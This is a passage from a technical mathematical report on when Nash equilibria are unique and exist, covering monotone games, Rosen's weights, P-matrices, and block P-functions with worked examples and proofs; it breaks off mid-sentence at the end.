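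If K lies in a lower-dimensional affine subspace, the test is stricter than necessary, because only directions within K matter. Suppose one player chooses x1 and x2 with x1 + x2 = 1 to minimize the cost −x1·x2. The Jacobian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the test fails, but along the line the cost is x1² − x1, which is strongly convex.

In a monotone game, each player's cost is convex in their own strategy, which follows from comparing points where only that player's strategy differs. Convexity alone does not make a game monotone, because monotonicity also depends on the cross-effects between players. The symmetric part of the Jacobian averages each cross-effect with the one across the diagonal. Effects with opposite signs cancel at least partly, as in rock-paper-scissors, while effects with the same sign do not.

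#### The four-variable game

For the four-variable game, write w = (w1, w2, w3, w4) for changes in x1, x2, y1 and y2. Then

⟨w, Aw⟩ = (w1² + c·w1w4 + w4²) + (w2² + e·w2w3 + w3²).

The two brackets have no variable in common, so each must be positive on its own. The first is positive for all non-zero (w1, w4) exactly when |c| < 2, and the second is positive for all non-zero (w2, w3) exactly when |e| < 2. If K has an interior, F is therefore strongly monotone exactly when |c| and |e| are both below 2. The strong monotonicity constant is 1 − ½·max(|c|, |e|).

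Take c = 6 and e = 0.5. If x1 rises by 1 and y2 falls by 1, F changes by (−5, 0, 0, −1). The inner product of this change with the move is −5 + 1 = −4, so the game is not even monotone.

#### Costs that are not quadratic

With quadratic costs, the Jacobian is the same everywhere, so one eigenvalue calculation is enough to test monotonicity. Otherwise the test has to hold at infinitely many points. Scutari and colleagues suggest testing one fixed matrix instead. Each diagonal entry is the least value of the corresponding entry of the Jacobian, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the greatest absolute value of the corresponding entry. If this matrix is positive definite, F is strongly monotone. For example, suppose two players each choose one number, their own second derivatives are always at least 3, and the cross-derivatives never exceed 1 and 4 in absolute value. The matrix has rows (3,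 −1) and (−4, 3), and its symmetric part has smallest eigenvalue ½, so F is strongly monotone with constant ½ for any costs within these bounds.

The shortcut can miss monotone games, because the worst values of different entries may never occur at the same point. A fast exact test is unlikely to exist. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding monotonicity is strongly NP-hard for games with polynomial payoffs when some player's payoff has degree three or more in that player's own strategy.

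Leon and colleagues offer a sequence of sufficient tests for monotonicity. Monotonicity means that a certain polynomial in the strategies x and the direction w is never negative. One way to prove this is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, plus terms that the constraints on x and w make non-negative. A computer can search for such an expression of a given degree in polynomial time. If it finds none, it can try a higher degree, which takes more computation. Leon and colleagues show that almost all monotone games pass at some finite degree, though the degree may be too high to be practical.

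#### How restrictive the condition is: congestion games

In an atomic splittable congestion game, each player splits its traffic over several roads. A unit of traffic on a road costs f(s), where s is the total load on that road. In *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, Harks (2026) determines exactly which cost functions make every such game monotone.

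Two players are enough to see where the limit comes from. Suppose player 1 carries all the load s on a road, and let k = s·f″(s)/f′(s), which measures how sharply the cost curves upwards. For that road, the Jacobian of F is f′(s) times the matrix with rows (2 + k, 1 + k) and (1, 2). The off-diagonal entries of its symmetric part are 1 + k/2, so the smallest eigenvalue is non-negative when

2(2 + k) ≥ (1 + k/2)².

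This simplifies to k ≤ 6 when k > −2. It is the worst case, because for a given total load the Jacobian depends linearly on how the players divide that load.

For n players, Harks's limit is k ≤ 2 + 4/(n − 1). If the cost is a power of the load, s^d, then k = d − 1. Integer powers up to 7 therefore satisfy this limit with two players, up to 5 with three, and up to 3 with six or more. The last case is consistent with an older theorem Harks cites, which gives uniqueness for the first three powers.

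If, in addition, the marginal cost f(s) + s·f′(s) is strictly increasing, F is strictly monotone and the equilibrium is unique. Harks also proves a converse. If a family of cost functions is closed under positive scaling and the addition of constants, and contains a function outside this class, then some game with costs from the family and bounded convex strategy sets has more than one equilibrium. So a network designer who controls the costs but does not know the players' strategy sets cannot guarantee uniqueness under a condition weaker than strict monotonicity. A designer who knows the strategy sets may be able to, since a particular game with costs outside the class can still have a single equilibrium.

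### Rosen's weights

Rosen's uniqueness theorem assumes diagonal strict concavity, a weaker condition than strict monotonicity. It holds if the weighted map F^r = (r_1F^1, …, r_NF^N) is strictly monotone for some choice of positive weights r_i, where F^i is player i's part of the gradient map. These are the same weights as in his normalised equilibria. The condition's name refers to concavity because Rosen stated it for payoffs.

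*Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) restates Rosen's theorem that a game on a product set has at most one Nash equilibrium if it satisfies the condition for some positive weights. Rosen proved this for bounded sets, where an equilibrium always exists, but Altman and colleagues point out that the uniqueness proof also works on unbounded sets. To apply the matrix test above to F^r, one multiplies player i's rows of the Jacobian by r_i for each player, adds the transpose of the resulting matrix, and checks that the sum is positive definite at every point.

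Many authors need only equal weights. For example, *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves that its equilibrium is unique by verifying Rosen's condition with every weight equal to one.

When K is a product set, the variational inequality splits into one inequality per player, and multiplying player i's inequality by the weight r_i does not change which points satisfy it. So VI(K, F^r) and VI(K, F) have the same solutions, and if the first has a unique solution, so does the second.

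When players share a constraint, the variational inequality does not split into a separate one for each player, so rescaling one player's cost can change the variational equilibrium, as it did in the machine example.

Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, explain this through the Lagrange multipliers. Tripling a player's cost triples that player's multiplier for the shared constraint and nothing else has to change, so the set of equilibria stays the same. A variational equilibrium requires equal multipliers, so it has to change. Their example is electric cars sharing a limited supply of power, where a weight of 3 could stand for a more urgent need to charge. Giving that car a larger share is then justified only if someone has measured the need accurately, which is doubtful if drivers report it themselves.

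### Choosing weights in the four-variable game

Give player 1 weight r1 and player 2 weight r2. The expression to test becomes

(r1·w1² + r1c·w1w4 + r2·w4²) + (r1·w2² + r2e·w2w3 + r2·w3²).

The first bracket is positive for all non-zero (w1, w4) exactly when r1²c² < 4r1r2, that is, when r2/r1 > c²/4. The second is positive exactly when r2²e² < 4r1r2, that is, when r2/r1 < 4/e². A ratio that satisfies both exists exactly when c²/4 < 4/e², that is, when |ce| < 4.

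With c = 6 and e = 0.5, the product is 3, so suitable weights exist even though the unweighted test fails. The ratio r2/r1 must lie between 9 and 16. For r1 = 1 and r2 = 12, the brackets are

w1² + 6w1w4 + 12w4² and w2² + 6w2w3 + 12w3²,

and both are positive, since 6² is less than 4 · 12. The weighted map is strongly monotone with a constant of about 0.23. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium on every product of closed convex sets, bounded or not.

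Player 1 is very sensitive to player 2, while player 2 hardly responds to player 1. A large weight on player 2 increases the contribution of that player's own curvature enough to offset the cross-effect of 6. The weight also magnifies the cross-effect of 0.5 in the other direction, but this is small enough that the curvature still offsets both.

The restriction to product sets matters. Suppose all four numbers lie between −1 and 1 and the players share the constraint x1 + y2 = 0. Any solution has x2 = y1 = 0, so only x1 remains to be found. Raising x1 by one unit lowers y2 by one unit, and the inner product of F with this move is x1 + 6y2 − y2 = −4x1. The variational inequality then has three solutions, at x1 = −1, 0 and 1. With weights 1 and 12 the inner product is 7x1, and only x1 = 0 is a solution. This proves that the normalised equilibrium for these weights is unique, but not that VI(K,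 F) has a single solution.

For games too large to work out by hand, Sharma (2025), in *Small-Gain Nash*, describes a procedure for finding weights automatically. It estimates how strongly each player's cost curves in that player's own strategy and how large the cross-effects are, and then searches for weights that make F strongly monotone. With two players, the workable ratios form a band, like the one from 9 to 16 above. But the procedure keeps only the size of each player's effect on the other, not which coordinates are involved. In the four-variable game it would require

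(r1|c| + r2|e|)² < 4r1r2,

and since the left-hand side is never less than 4|ce|·r1r2, this is possible only if |ce| < 1. It misses the case (6, 0.5). Sharma acknowledges that the test is conservative, which is the price of summarising each pair of players with a few numbers.

### When no weights work

If the players are interchangeable, unequal weights cannot help, because equal weights work whenever any weights do. Suppose the weights (1, 5) make F^r strictly monotone in a symmetric two-player game. By symmetry, (5, 1) do too. The inner product in the definition is linear in the weights, so adding the two inequalities shows that the equal weights (6, 6) also work. With more players, the same argument works by averaging over all permutations of the players.

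Altman and colleagues study a symmetric game in which two players bid for shares of a prize. Player i pays their bid b_i and receives a fraction b_i/(b1 + b2) of the prize. The game has a unique equilibrium, but the matrix test fails for every choice of weights because its condition does not hold where one bid is zero.

Despite this failure, (¼, ¼) is the only equilibrium in this two-player case. The shares add up to one, so with equal weights the cross-effects cancel, and the symmetric part is positive definite wherever both bids are positive. No equilibrium has a zero bid, because a lone bidder would want to bid less, and if nobody bid, any positive bid would win everything. The uniqueness proof only compares equilibria with each other, so strict monotonicity on the positive bids is enough. For more general versions, Altman and colleagues extend Rosen's condition by dividing the strategies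 by a function of all of them before comparing two points.

In the four-variable game, no weights satisfy the monotonicity condition once |ce| reaches 4. But if each player can choose any point of the plane, there is only one equilibrium, whatever c and e are. The second and fourth components of F are x2 and y2, so both must be zero at an equilibrium. The cross-effects then vanish, so x1 and y1 must be zero too. Weighted monotonicity fails anyway because it adds up the changes in all four coordinates, and a large negative term in one can outweigh the positive terms in the rest.

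## What is a P-function, and why does it need box-shaped strategy sets?

A map is a P-function if at least one coordinate contributes a positive term to the inner product, however negative the other terms are. This condition is weaker than strict monotonicity. If K is a box, it still rules out a second equilibrium, including in some games where no choice of Rosen's weights works.

### P-matrices

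In the linear case, a P-function is given by a P-matrix, which is a square matrix whose principal minors are all positive. A principal minor is the determinant of what is left after deleting some of the rows (or none) and the columns with the same numbers. A 2-by-2 matrix has three principal minors, namely its two diagonal entries and its determinant, and an n-by-n matrix has 2^n − 1.

The name comes from Fiedler and Pták (1962), in *On matrices with non-positive off-diagonal elements and positive principal minors*. They showed that A is a P-matrix exactly when, for every non-zero vector w, some coordinate h has w_h(Aw)_h > 0. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 6) and (0, 1) is a P-matrix because its three principal minors all equal 1. It sends w = (1, −1) to (−5, −1), so the products w_h(Aw)_h are −5 and 1. One product is positive, as the condition requires, but their sum is negative,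 so the matrix is not positive definite.

To prove this, suppose that some principal minor is zero or negative. The minor is the product of the eigenvalues of its submatrix, and non-real eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs with positive products, so the submatrix has a real eigenvalue λ ≤ 0. Let w be a real eigenvector for λ, with zeros added in the deleted coordinates. Then w_h(Aw)_h is λw_h² in the coordinates that remain and zero elsewhere, so no product is positive.

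Conversely, suppose that some non-zero w gives no positive product. Let v be the vector of non-zero coordinates of w, and let B be the corresponding principal submatrix. The numbers d_h = −(Bv)_h/v_h are non-negative. If D is the diagonal matrix with these entries, then (B + D)v = 0, so B + D has determinant zero. If all the principal minors of B were positive, this determinant would equal det B plus non-negative terms and would therefore be positive. So at least one principal minor of B is not positive.

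Every positive definite matrix A is a P-matrix, because if the sum of the terms xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ is positive for every nonzero x, at least one term must be positive. Moré and Rheinboldt (1970), in *On P- and S-Functions and Related Classes of n-Dimensional Nonlinear Mappings*, list other cases, such as matrices in which each diagonal entry is positive and exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Parise and Ozdaglar note that a symmetric matrix is a P-matrix exactly when it is positive definite. In a potential game with quadratic costs, the Jacobian is symmetric, so the P-matrix test adds nothing to the test for positive definiteness.

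### The linear complementarity problem

Given a matrix A and a vector z, the linear complementarity problem is to find a vector x such that x and Ax − z have no negative entries and, in each coordinate, at least one of them is zero. This is VI(K, F) with F(x) = Ax − z and K the set of all non-negative vectors. Any game with quadratic costs and non-negative strategies takes this form, where z contains each player's incentive to act when everyone else does nothing.

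The classical theorem states that the problem has exactly one solution for every z if and only if A is a P-matrix. Moré (1974), in *Classes of Functions and Feasibility Conditions in Nonlinear Complementarity Problems*, credits it to many researchers, including Cottle, Dantzig and Ingleton.

If A is not a P-matrix, some z has two solutions. Take a non-zero w for which no product w_h(Aw)_h is positive, and let u = Aw. Write w as w⁺ − w⁻, where w⁺ holds the positive entries and w⁻ the absolute values of the negative ones, and split u in the same way. Let z = Aw⁺ − u⁺. Then Ax − z equals u⁺ at x = w⁺ and u⁻ at x = w⁻. Since w_h and u_h are never both positive or both negative, both points satisfy the zero condition in every coordinate.

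For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), with determinant −3. The vector w = (1, −1) gives u = (−1, 1) and z = (1, 1), and the construction produces the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the corresponding game, the players have costs ½x1² + 2x1x2 − x1 and ½x2² + 2x1x2 − x2, and these solutions are equilibria in which one player chooses 1 and the other chooses 0. A third equilibrium is (⅓, ⅓). With z = (−1, −1), the only equilibrium is (0, 0). So a modeller who knows the cross-effects but not the incentives in z can guarantee uniqueness only if A is a P-matrix.

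### P-functions and the proof on a box

Moré and Rheinboldt extended the idea from matrices to maps. F is a P-function on K if, for any two different points x and y in K, some coordinate h satisfies

(F_h(x) − F_h(y))(x_h − y_h) > 0.

The coordinate with the positive product may differ from one pair of points to another. Every strictly monotone map is a P-function, and so is every map F(x) = Ax + a in which A is a P-matrix. A P-function never takes the same value at two different points, because every product for that pair would be zero. It also stays a P-function if we add smooth convex terms to each player's cost, provided each term depends on only one of that player's own coordinates, because such terms never lower the products.

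Suppose that K is a box and that x and y both solve VI(K, F). Pick a coordinate h and replace x_h by y_h, leaving the rest of x alone. The new point is in K because K is a box, so the inequality at x gives F_h(x)(y_h − x_h) ≥ 0. The same replacement in y gives F_h(y)(x_h − y_h) ≥ 0. Adding the two gives

(F_h(x) − F_h(y))(x_h − y_h) ≤ 0.

This holds for every coordinate, which is possible for a P-function only if x = y. Moré gives this argument in one line for non-negative vectors.

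The replacement step fails on other sets. The earlier four-variable game had c = 6, e = 0.5, strategies between −1 and 1 and the shared constraint x1 + y2 = 0. Its variational inequality has three solutions, including the origin and the point with x1 = 1, y2 = −1 and the other two coordinates zero. At the second point, F is −5 in the x1 coordinate and −1 in the y2 coordinate. The products for the two points are therefore −5 in x1 and 1 in y2, so this pair satisfies the P-function condition because the y2 product is positive.

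On a box, we could follow the proof and raise y2 from −1 to 0 while leaving x1 at 1. The inner product of F with this move is −1, so the point could not be a solution. But here the constraint also forces x1 down to 0, which adds 5 to the inner product. The total is 4, so the inequality holds.

A player's own budget can block the replacement in the same way. A player who has ten hours and spends six on activity A and four on activity B cannot raise x_A without lowering x_B. The proof then no longer applies, even though the strategy sets of two such players still form a product set.

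### Existence on unbounded boxes

On a bounded box, a variational inequality with a continuous function has a solution by Brouwer's theorem, and if the function is a P-function, that solution is unique. On an unbounded box, there may be no solution. An example of Moré's corresponds to a game in which players 1 and 2 choose non-negative numbers x1 and x2, with costs e^(−x1) + x1x2 and ½x2² respectively. Player 2 always chooses 0, so player 1 faces the cost e^(−x1). This cost keeps falling as x1 grows, so there is no equilibrium.

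The gradient map here is (−e^(−x1) + x2, x2), and both components are positive at (1, 2). Moré proves that if a continuous monotone map on the non-negative vectors has all components positive at some point, then a solution exists. The example shows that this result does not extend to P-functions.

A uniform P-function avoids the problem. For some fixed η > 0 and all x and y in K, it satisfies

max over h of (F_h(x) − F_h(y))(x_h − y_h) ≥ η‖x − y‖².

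If F is also continuous, VI(K, F) has exactly one solution on every non-empty closed box, bounded or not. The proof follows the one for strongly monotone maps. Pick x₀ in K and suppose that x is further from it than ‖F(x₀)‖/η. For the coordinate h that attains the maximum,

F_h(x)(x_h − x₀_h) ≥ ‖x − x₀‖ · (η‖x − x₀‖ − ‖F(x₀)‖) > 0.

We can move coordinate h alone back to its value at x₀ and stay in K. This move makes an obtuse angle with F(x), so x is not a solution. The rest of the proof is as before, with K restricted to a bounded box around x₀.

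This also proves the remaining half of the complementarity theorem. If A is a P-matrix, the largest product w_h(Aw)_h is positive for every w of length one. It depends continuously on w, so it has a positive minimum η over all such vectors. Scaling w by t multiplies the products by t², so Ax − z is a uniform P-function with constant η.

### The Gale–Nikaido theorem

When a map F is not affine, we can test its Jacobian at each point. Gale and Nikaidô (1965) proved in *The Jacobian Matrix and Global Univalence of Mappings* that if F is differentiable on a rectangle (another name for a box) and its Jacobian is a P-matrix at every point, then F is one-to-one. Gowda and Ravindran (2000) point out in *Algebraic Univalence Theorems for Nonsmooth Functions* that Gale and Nikaidô proved the stronger result that F is a P-function, so the uniqueness proof above applies.

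Olech, Parthasarathy and Ravindran (1989), in *A Class of Globally Univalent Differentiable Mappings*, recall that a map whose Jacobian determinant is never zero, a weaker condition than the P-matrix condition, need not be one-to-one. For example, the map from (u, v) to (e^u cos v, e^u sin v) has determinant e^(2u), which is always positive, but it takes the same value at v and v + 2π. The diagonal entries of its Jacobian are e^u cos v, so the P-matrix condition fails once v reaches π/2.

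The theorem is harder to prove than the corresponding test for monotonicity. That test averages the Jacobian over a segment, and an average of positive definite matrices is positive definite. An average of P-matrices need not be a P-matrix. Consider

F = (x1 + 2x2² + x2³, x2 + 2x1² + x1³).

F maps both (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to (2, 2), so it is not one-to-one. The diagonal entries of its Jacobian are 1, and the determinant is 1 − x1x2(4 + 3x1)(4 + 3x2). For strategies between −1 and 1, the determinant is at least 1 when x1 and x2 have opposite signs, and it is also positive when both are close to zero. The Jacobian is therefore a P-matrix throughout the strip where x1 + x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, a convex set that contains both points. Along the segment between them, however, the average of the Jacobian is a matrix with every entry 1, which sends (1, −1) to zero. The theorem does not apply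 to any rectangle that contains the two points, because the rectangle also contains (1, 1), where the determinant is −48.

Gowda and Ravindran's proof shows how the rectangle enters. For a bounded rectangle K, they extend F to the whole space by the map

u ↦ F(p) + u − p, where p is the projection of u onto K.

Projecting onto a rectangle clips each coordinate separately. Where a coordinate is clipped, the corresponding column of the extended map's Jacobian is a column of the identity matrix, and the other columns come from the Jacobian of F. Every principal minor of the extended map's Jacobian is therefore either 1 or a principal minor of the Jacobian of F, so the extended map's Jacobian is also a P-matrix. The topological degree counts the solutions of an equation, each with the sign of its Jacobian determinant, and here the degree is 1. Since every determinant is positive, each solution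 counts as +1, so there is only one solution.

This also directly implies that the variational inequality has at most one solution. If p solves VI(K, F), the point u = p − F(p) projects to p, so the extended map is zero at u. Two different solutions would therefore give two different zeros, which the extended map cannot have.

On a slanted edge, such as the line x_A + x_B = 10 that bounds the triangle of hours, projection mixes the coordinates. Let w be a vector of length one along the edge and V the Jacobian of F. At points outside the triangle that project onto the edge, the determinant of the extended map is ⟨w, Vw⟩. This is the inner product from the definition of monotonicity, not a principal minor of V, and it can be negative even when V is a P-matrix. For example, it is −2 on this edge if V has rows (1, 6) and (0, 1).

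On a bounded rectangle, the P-matrix condition is stronger than necessary. Herbert Scarf conjectured that it is needed only on the boundary, and Garcia and Zangwill proved this in *On univalence and P-matrices* (1979). In Gowda and Ravindran's version, the determinant only has to be positive in the interior. The extended map is still one-to-one, so the equilibrium is unique. For complementarity problems, *On the Uniqueness of Solutions for Nonlinear and Mixed Complementarity Problems* (Simsek, Ozdaglar and Acemoglu, 2005) requires only part of the condition, and only at the solutions, so checking it requires some knowledge of where they lie.

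If the rectangle is unbounded, a Jacobian that is a P-matrix at every point still guarantees at most one solution, but a solution may not exist. The Jacobian in Moré's example is a P-matrix everywhere, but its first diagonal entry, e^(−x1), approaches zero as x1 grows. Arefizadeh and Nedić prove that if a uniform P-function on a box is continuously differentiable, no principal submatrix of its Jacobian can shrink a vector to less than η times its length, so no diagonal entry can approach zero.

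Parise and Ozdaglar use a stronger condition on the Jacobian to guarantee a uniform P-function. The change in F_h between two points equals row h of the Jacobian, evaluated at some point between them, times the displacement, but that point may differ from row to row. Their uniform P-matrix condition therefore applies to every matrix whose rows come from the Jacobian at possibly different points, and it requires one positive lower bound for all of them. The map on the strip fails this condition because taking the first row at (−1, 1) and the second at (1, −1) gives the matrix with rows (1, 7) and (7, 1), which has a negative determinant.

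### Weights that depend on the points compared

Parise and Ozdaglar use another form of Fiedler and Pták's theorem, in which A is a P-matrix exactly when, for every non-zero w, there is a diagonal matrix H_w with positive diagonal entries such that ⟨w, H_wAw⟩ > 0. This inner product is a weighted sum of the products w_i(Aw)_i. If one of these products is positive, a large enough weight on it makes the sum positive. If none is positive, the sum is at most zero for any choice of positive weights.

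Rosen's condition also uses positive weights, but they must be the same for every pair of points. If Rosen's weights exist, F is a P-function, because a positive weighted sum contains a positive term. With two players who each choose one number and an affine F, the converse also holds. Let the Jacobian have rows (a, b) and (c′, d), with a, d and ad − bc′ positive. The weights r1 and r2 work if

(r1b + r2c′)² < 4r1r2ad.

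If b and c′ are both non-zero, weights with r1|b| = r2|c′| work. They make the left-hand side 4r1r2bc′ if b and c′ have the same sign and zero if they do not, and both values are smaller than the right-hand side. If b or c′ is zero, a large enough weight on the player whose cost contains no cross-effect works.

#### The three-player cycle

With three players, the two conditions separate. Suppose that each player chooses one number and is affected only by the next player, so that player i has cost ½(x^i)² + 4x^i·x^(i+1), and player 3 is followed by player 1. Then F^i = x^i + 4x^(i+1), and the Jacobian is

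| | x^1 | x^2 | x^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F^1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| F^2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| F^3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are 1. Each 2-by-2 principal minor is also 1, because one of its two off-diagonal entries is zero. The full determinant is 1 + 4³ = 65. So the Jacobian is a P-matrix, and the game has exactly one equilibrium on every closed box. If the box contains the origin, the origin is the equilibrium.

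No fixed weights work. The game looks the same after each player takes the next one's place, so averaging over these shifts shows, as in the symmetric games above, that equal weights work if any do. With equal weights, the expression to test is

w1² + w2² + w3² + 4(w1w2 + w2w3 + w3w1).

At w = (1, 1, −2), this is 6 − 12 = −6, so equal weights fail and no others can succeed.

The products at this w are 5, −7 and −4. With weights (3, 1, 1), their sum is 15 − 7 − 4 = 4. But for w = (−2, 1, 1) the products are −4, 5 and −7, and the same weights give −14. Here the large weight has to go on the second coordinate. Each direction has weights that make the sum positive, but no single set of weights works for every direction.

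The equilibrium is unique because a change in one player's strategy returns around the cycle with the opposite sign. If the strategies have no limits, a rise of 1 in x^1 lowers player 3's best response by 4, which raises player 2's by 16, which lowers player 1's by 64. The original rise therefore cannot sustain itself, although players who keep adjusting in this way may never converge. If the cross-effect is a number k ≥ 0 instead of 4, the determinant is 1 + k³, so the P-matrix condition holds for every k, but Rosen's weights exist only for k below 2.

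### The four-variable game on a square

List the coordinates of the four-variable game in the order x1, y1, x2, y2, reordering the rows and columns of its Jacobian together:

| | x1 | y1 | x2 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + c·y2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | c |
| y1 + e·x2 | 0 | 1 | e | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every entry below the diagonal is zero, and this remains true after deleting rows and the matching columns. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so all fifteen principal minors are 1 for any c and e. If each player chooses a point of the square [−1, 1]², the joint strategy set is a box, and the game has exactly one equilibrium, at the origin. Adding linear terms to the costs may move the equilibrium, but it remains unique.

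Rosen's condition covers only the games with |ce| < 4, because it gives both of a player's coordinates the same weight. If each coordinate could have its own weight, we could find fixed weights that satisfy the condition for any given c and e. The cross-effect c requires a large weight on y2 relative to x1, and e requires a large weight on x2 relative to y1. These requirements conflict only when x1 and x2 share one weight and y1 and y2 share another. On a box, giving coordinates separate weights doesn't change the solutions, because the variational inequality splits coordinate by coordinate. If a budget ties x1 to x2, the inequality splits only player by player, and weighting x1 and x2 differently can change the solutions.

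## Why do vector strategies call for block P-functions?

The four-variable game has one equilibrium when the joint strategy set is a box, whatever c and e are, but it can have several on other product sets. Suppose that c = e = 4 and each player must choose two equal numbers. Player 1 then chooses a point (s, s) and player 2 a point (t, t), with s and t between −1 and 1. Each strategy set is a diagonal of the square [−1, 1]², so K is a product of convex sets but not a box.

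On the diagonals, player 1's cost is s² + 4st and player 2's is t² + 4st. Let clip stand for cutting a number off at −1 and 1. The best responses are

s = clip(−2t) and t = clip(−2s),

and three pairs (s, t) satisfy both equations: (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The costs are still strongly convex in each player's own strategy, and F is still a uniform P-function, because its Jacobian is a P-matrix. But these properties don't guarantee a unique equilibrium here, as a comparison of the equilibrium at s = 1, t = −1 with the origin shows. The coordinates x1, x2, y1 and y2 differ by 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the components of F differ by −3, 1, 3 and −1. The products are −3, 1, −3 and 1, so x2 and y2 both satisfy the P-function condition. However, player 1 cannot move x2 without moving x1 by the same amount, so only the sum of player 1's two products matters. That sum is −2, and player 2's is also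 −2.

The diagonals have no interior, but the same problem arises with wider sets that do. Suppose each player can choose any point of the square whose two coordinates are at most 0.1 apart. If player 2 plays (−1, −0.9), player 1's gradient at (1, 0.9) is (−2.6, 0.9). Player 1 could reduce the cost by raising x1 or lowering x2, but x1 is already at its limit, and lowering x2 would force x1 down too. Lowering both by a small amount δ raises the cost by about 1.7δ, so (1, 0.9) is a best response. By symmetry, (−1, −0.9) is a best response to (1, 0.9).

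This version has five equilibria. They are the origin, the one just described, (0.15, 0.05) against (−0.15, −0.05), and the two obtained by reversing all the signs in the last two. If the permitted gap between the coordinates is w instead of 0.1, there are several equilibria when w is at most ⅔. For larger w the origin is the only equilibrium, although the set is not a square until w reaches 2.

An ordinary budget can have this effect too. Keep c = e = 4, and subtract 6x1 + 4x2 from player 1's cost and 6y1 + 4y2 from player 2's, so that both activities are attractive. If each effort can range from 0 to 1, the only equilibrium is for both players to put 1 into each activity. Now suppose that each player's two efforts can add up to at most 1. Both players always use the whole budget. If player 1 puts s into the first activity and player 2 puts t, their best responses are s = 2t − ½ and t =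 2s − ½, cut off at 0 and 1. There are again three equilibria: both players put everything into the first activity, both put everything into the second, or both split their effort evenly.

### The definition

The remedy is to add up each player's products before looking for a positive one. F is a block P-function on K if, for any two different points x and y in K, some player i satisfies

⟨F^i(x) − F^i(y), x^i − y^i⟩ > 0.

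It is a uniform block P-function if, for some fixed η > 0 and all x and y in K,

max over i of ⟨F^i(x) − F^i(y), x^i − y^i⟩ ≥ η‖x − y‖².

In a game, the inner product can be positive only if player i can lower their cost at x by starting to move towards y^i, or at y by starting to move towards x^i. So with a block P-function, for any two distinct points, at least one player can lower their cost in one of these ways.

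Like P-functions, block P-functions include every strictly monotone map and every map for which Rosen's weights exist. Every block P-function is a P-function, because each player's inner product is a sum of products over coordinates, and a positive sum has at least one positive term. If every strategy is a single number, the two classes are the same. Scutari and colleagues note that with only one block the condition becomes monotonicity, which here means strict monotonicity.

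The block condition also has the advantage that, unlike the coordinate condition, it does not depend on the axes that describe a player's strategy, since rotating the axes leaves inner products unchanged. In the four-variable game with c = e = 4, all the principal minors are 1 in the original axes. If each player uses axes along the two diagonals of the square, the principal minor for the main diagonals is 1 − ce/4, which is −3.

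F is a block P-function exactly when it is a P-function for every choice of perpendicular axes for each player. If the block condition fails for two points x and y, we can give each player an axis along x^i − y^i. The displacement x − y then has at most one non-zero coordinate per player, and the product in that coordinate is the player's whole inner product. None of these products is positive, so F is not a P-function in those axes. Conversely, if a player's inner product is positive, at least one of its coordinate products is positive in any axes, so a block P-function is a P-function in any axes.

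#### A warning about names

Many authors, including Scutari and colleagues, write "P-function" for what this report calls a block P-function. So do Facchinei and Pang, whose 2003 textbook is the usual reference for these theorems. Parise and Ozdaglar explain that the usual term is a P-function "with respect to the partition", and that they added "block" to avoid confusion.

Confusing the two definitions can lead to false conclusions. Scutari and colleagues state that a game has at most one equilibrium if F is a P function, which is correct under their definition because it compares the points player by player. A reader who assumed the coordinate definition would conclude that the game on the diagonals has one equilibrium, when it has three. The summary of *Nash equilibria* (2011), a book chapter on the variational approach, likewise mentions global uniqueness "using the P-property" without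 specifying which one. Arefizadeh and Nedić use the coordinate definition and say that it guarantees a unique solution when K has "an appropriate Cartesian structure", which for that definition has to be a box.

### The uniqueness proof

Let K be the product of the players' strategy sets and F a block P-function on K. Suppose that x and y both solve VI(K, F).

Pick a player i and replace x^i by y^i, leaving the other players' parts of x alone. The new point is in K, because K is a product set. The other players' terms in the variational inequality at x are then zero, which leaves

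⟨F^i(x), y^i − x^i⟩ ≥ 0.

Replacing y^i by x^i in y gives, in the same way,

⟨F^i(y), x^i − y^i⟩ ≥ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives

⟨F^i(x) − F^i(y), x^i − y^i⟩ ≤ 0.

This holds for every player, which the definition allows only if x = y.

This proof swaps a player's whole strategy instead of one coordinate at a time, as the proof for boxes did. The shape of each K^i therefore no longer matters, so it can be a triangle, a disc or a segment.

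A block P-function on K is also a block P-function on every subset of K. A game designer can therefore add a budget or cap for each player without creating a second equilibrium, provided that no player's limits depend on the other players' strategies.

### The existence proof

On bounded sets, a solution exists by Brouwer's theorem, so a continuous block P-function gives exactly one equilibrium. On unbounded sets, there may be none. Moré's example with the cost e^(−x1) + x1x2 has no equilibrium, although its gradient map is a P-function and, because each player chooses a single number, also a block P-function.

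The uniform condition guarantees an equilibrium on any product of non-empty, closed and convex sets if F is continuous. The proof truncates the sets and shows that the truncation makes no difference when the truncated sets are large enough.

Let y be any point of K. For each R > 0, let K_R^i be the set of points of K^i within distance R of y^i, and let K_R be the product of these sets. K_R is bounded, closed and convex, so VI(K_R, F) has a solution x. This solution may depend on R, but the next step gives a bound on its distance from y that does not depend on R.

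Since y^i is in K_R^i, player i could switch from x^i to y^i. The variational inequality therefore gives ⟨F^i(x), x^i − y^i⟩ ≤ 0. Subtracting ⟨F^i(y), x^i − y^i⟩ from both sides gives

⟨F^i(x) − F^i(y), x^i − y^i⟩ ≤ −⟨F^i(y), x^i − y^i⟩ ≤ ‖F(y)‖ · ‖x − y‖.

This holds for every player, including the one for whom the left-hand side is largest. For that player, the left-hand side is at least η‖x − y‖². Dividing by η‖x − y‖ gives

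‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖F(y)‖/η.

If R exceeds this bound, the solution x lies strictly within distance R of y, so the truncation does not block any short move from x. Therefore x solves VI(K, F), as in the proof for strongly monotone maps, and it is the only solution by the uniqueness proof above.

The equilibrium is therefore at most ‖F(y)‖/η from any feasible point y.

### When the four-variable game passes

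Let w1, w2, w3 and w4 again be the changes in x1, x2, y1 and y2. The two players' inner products are

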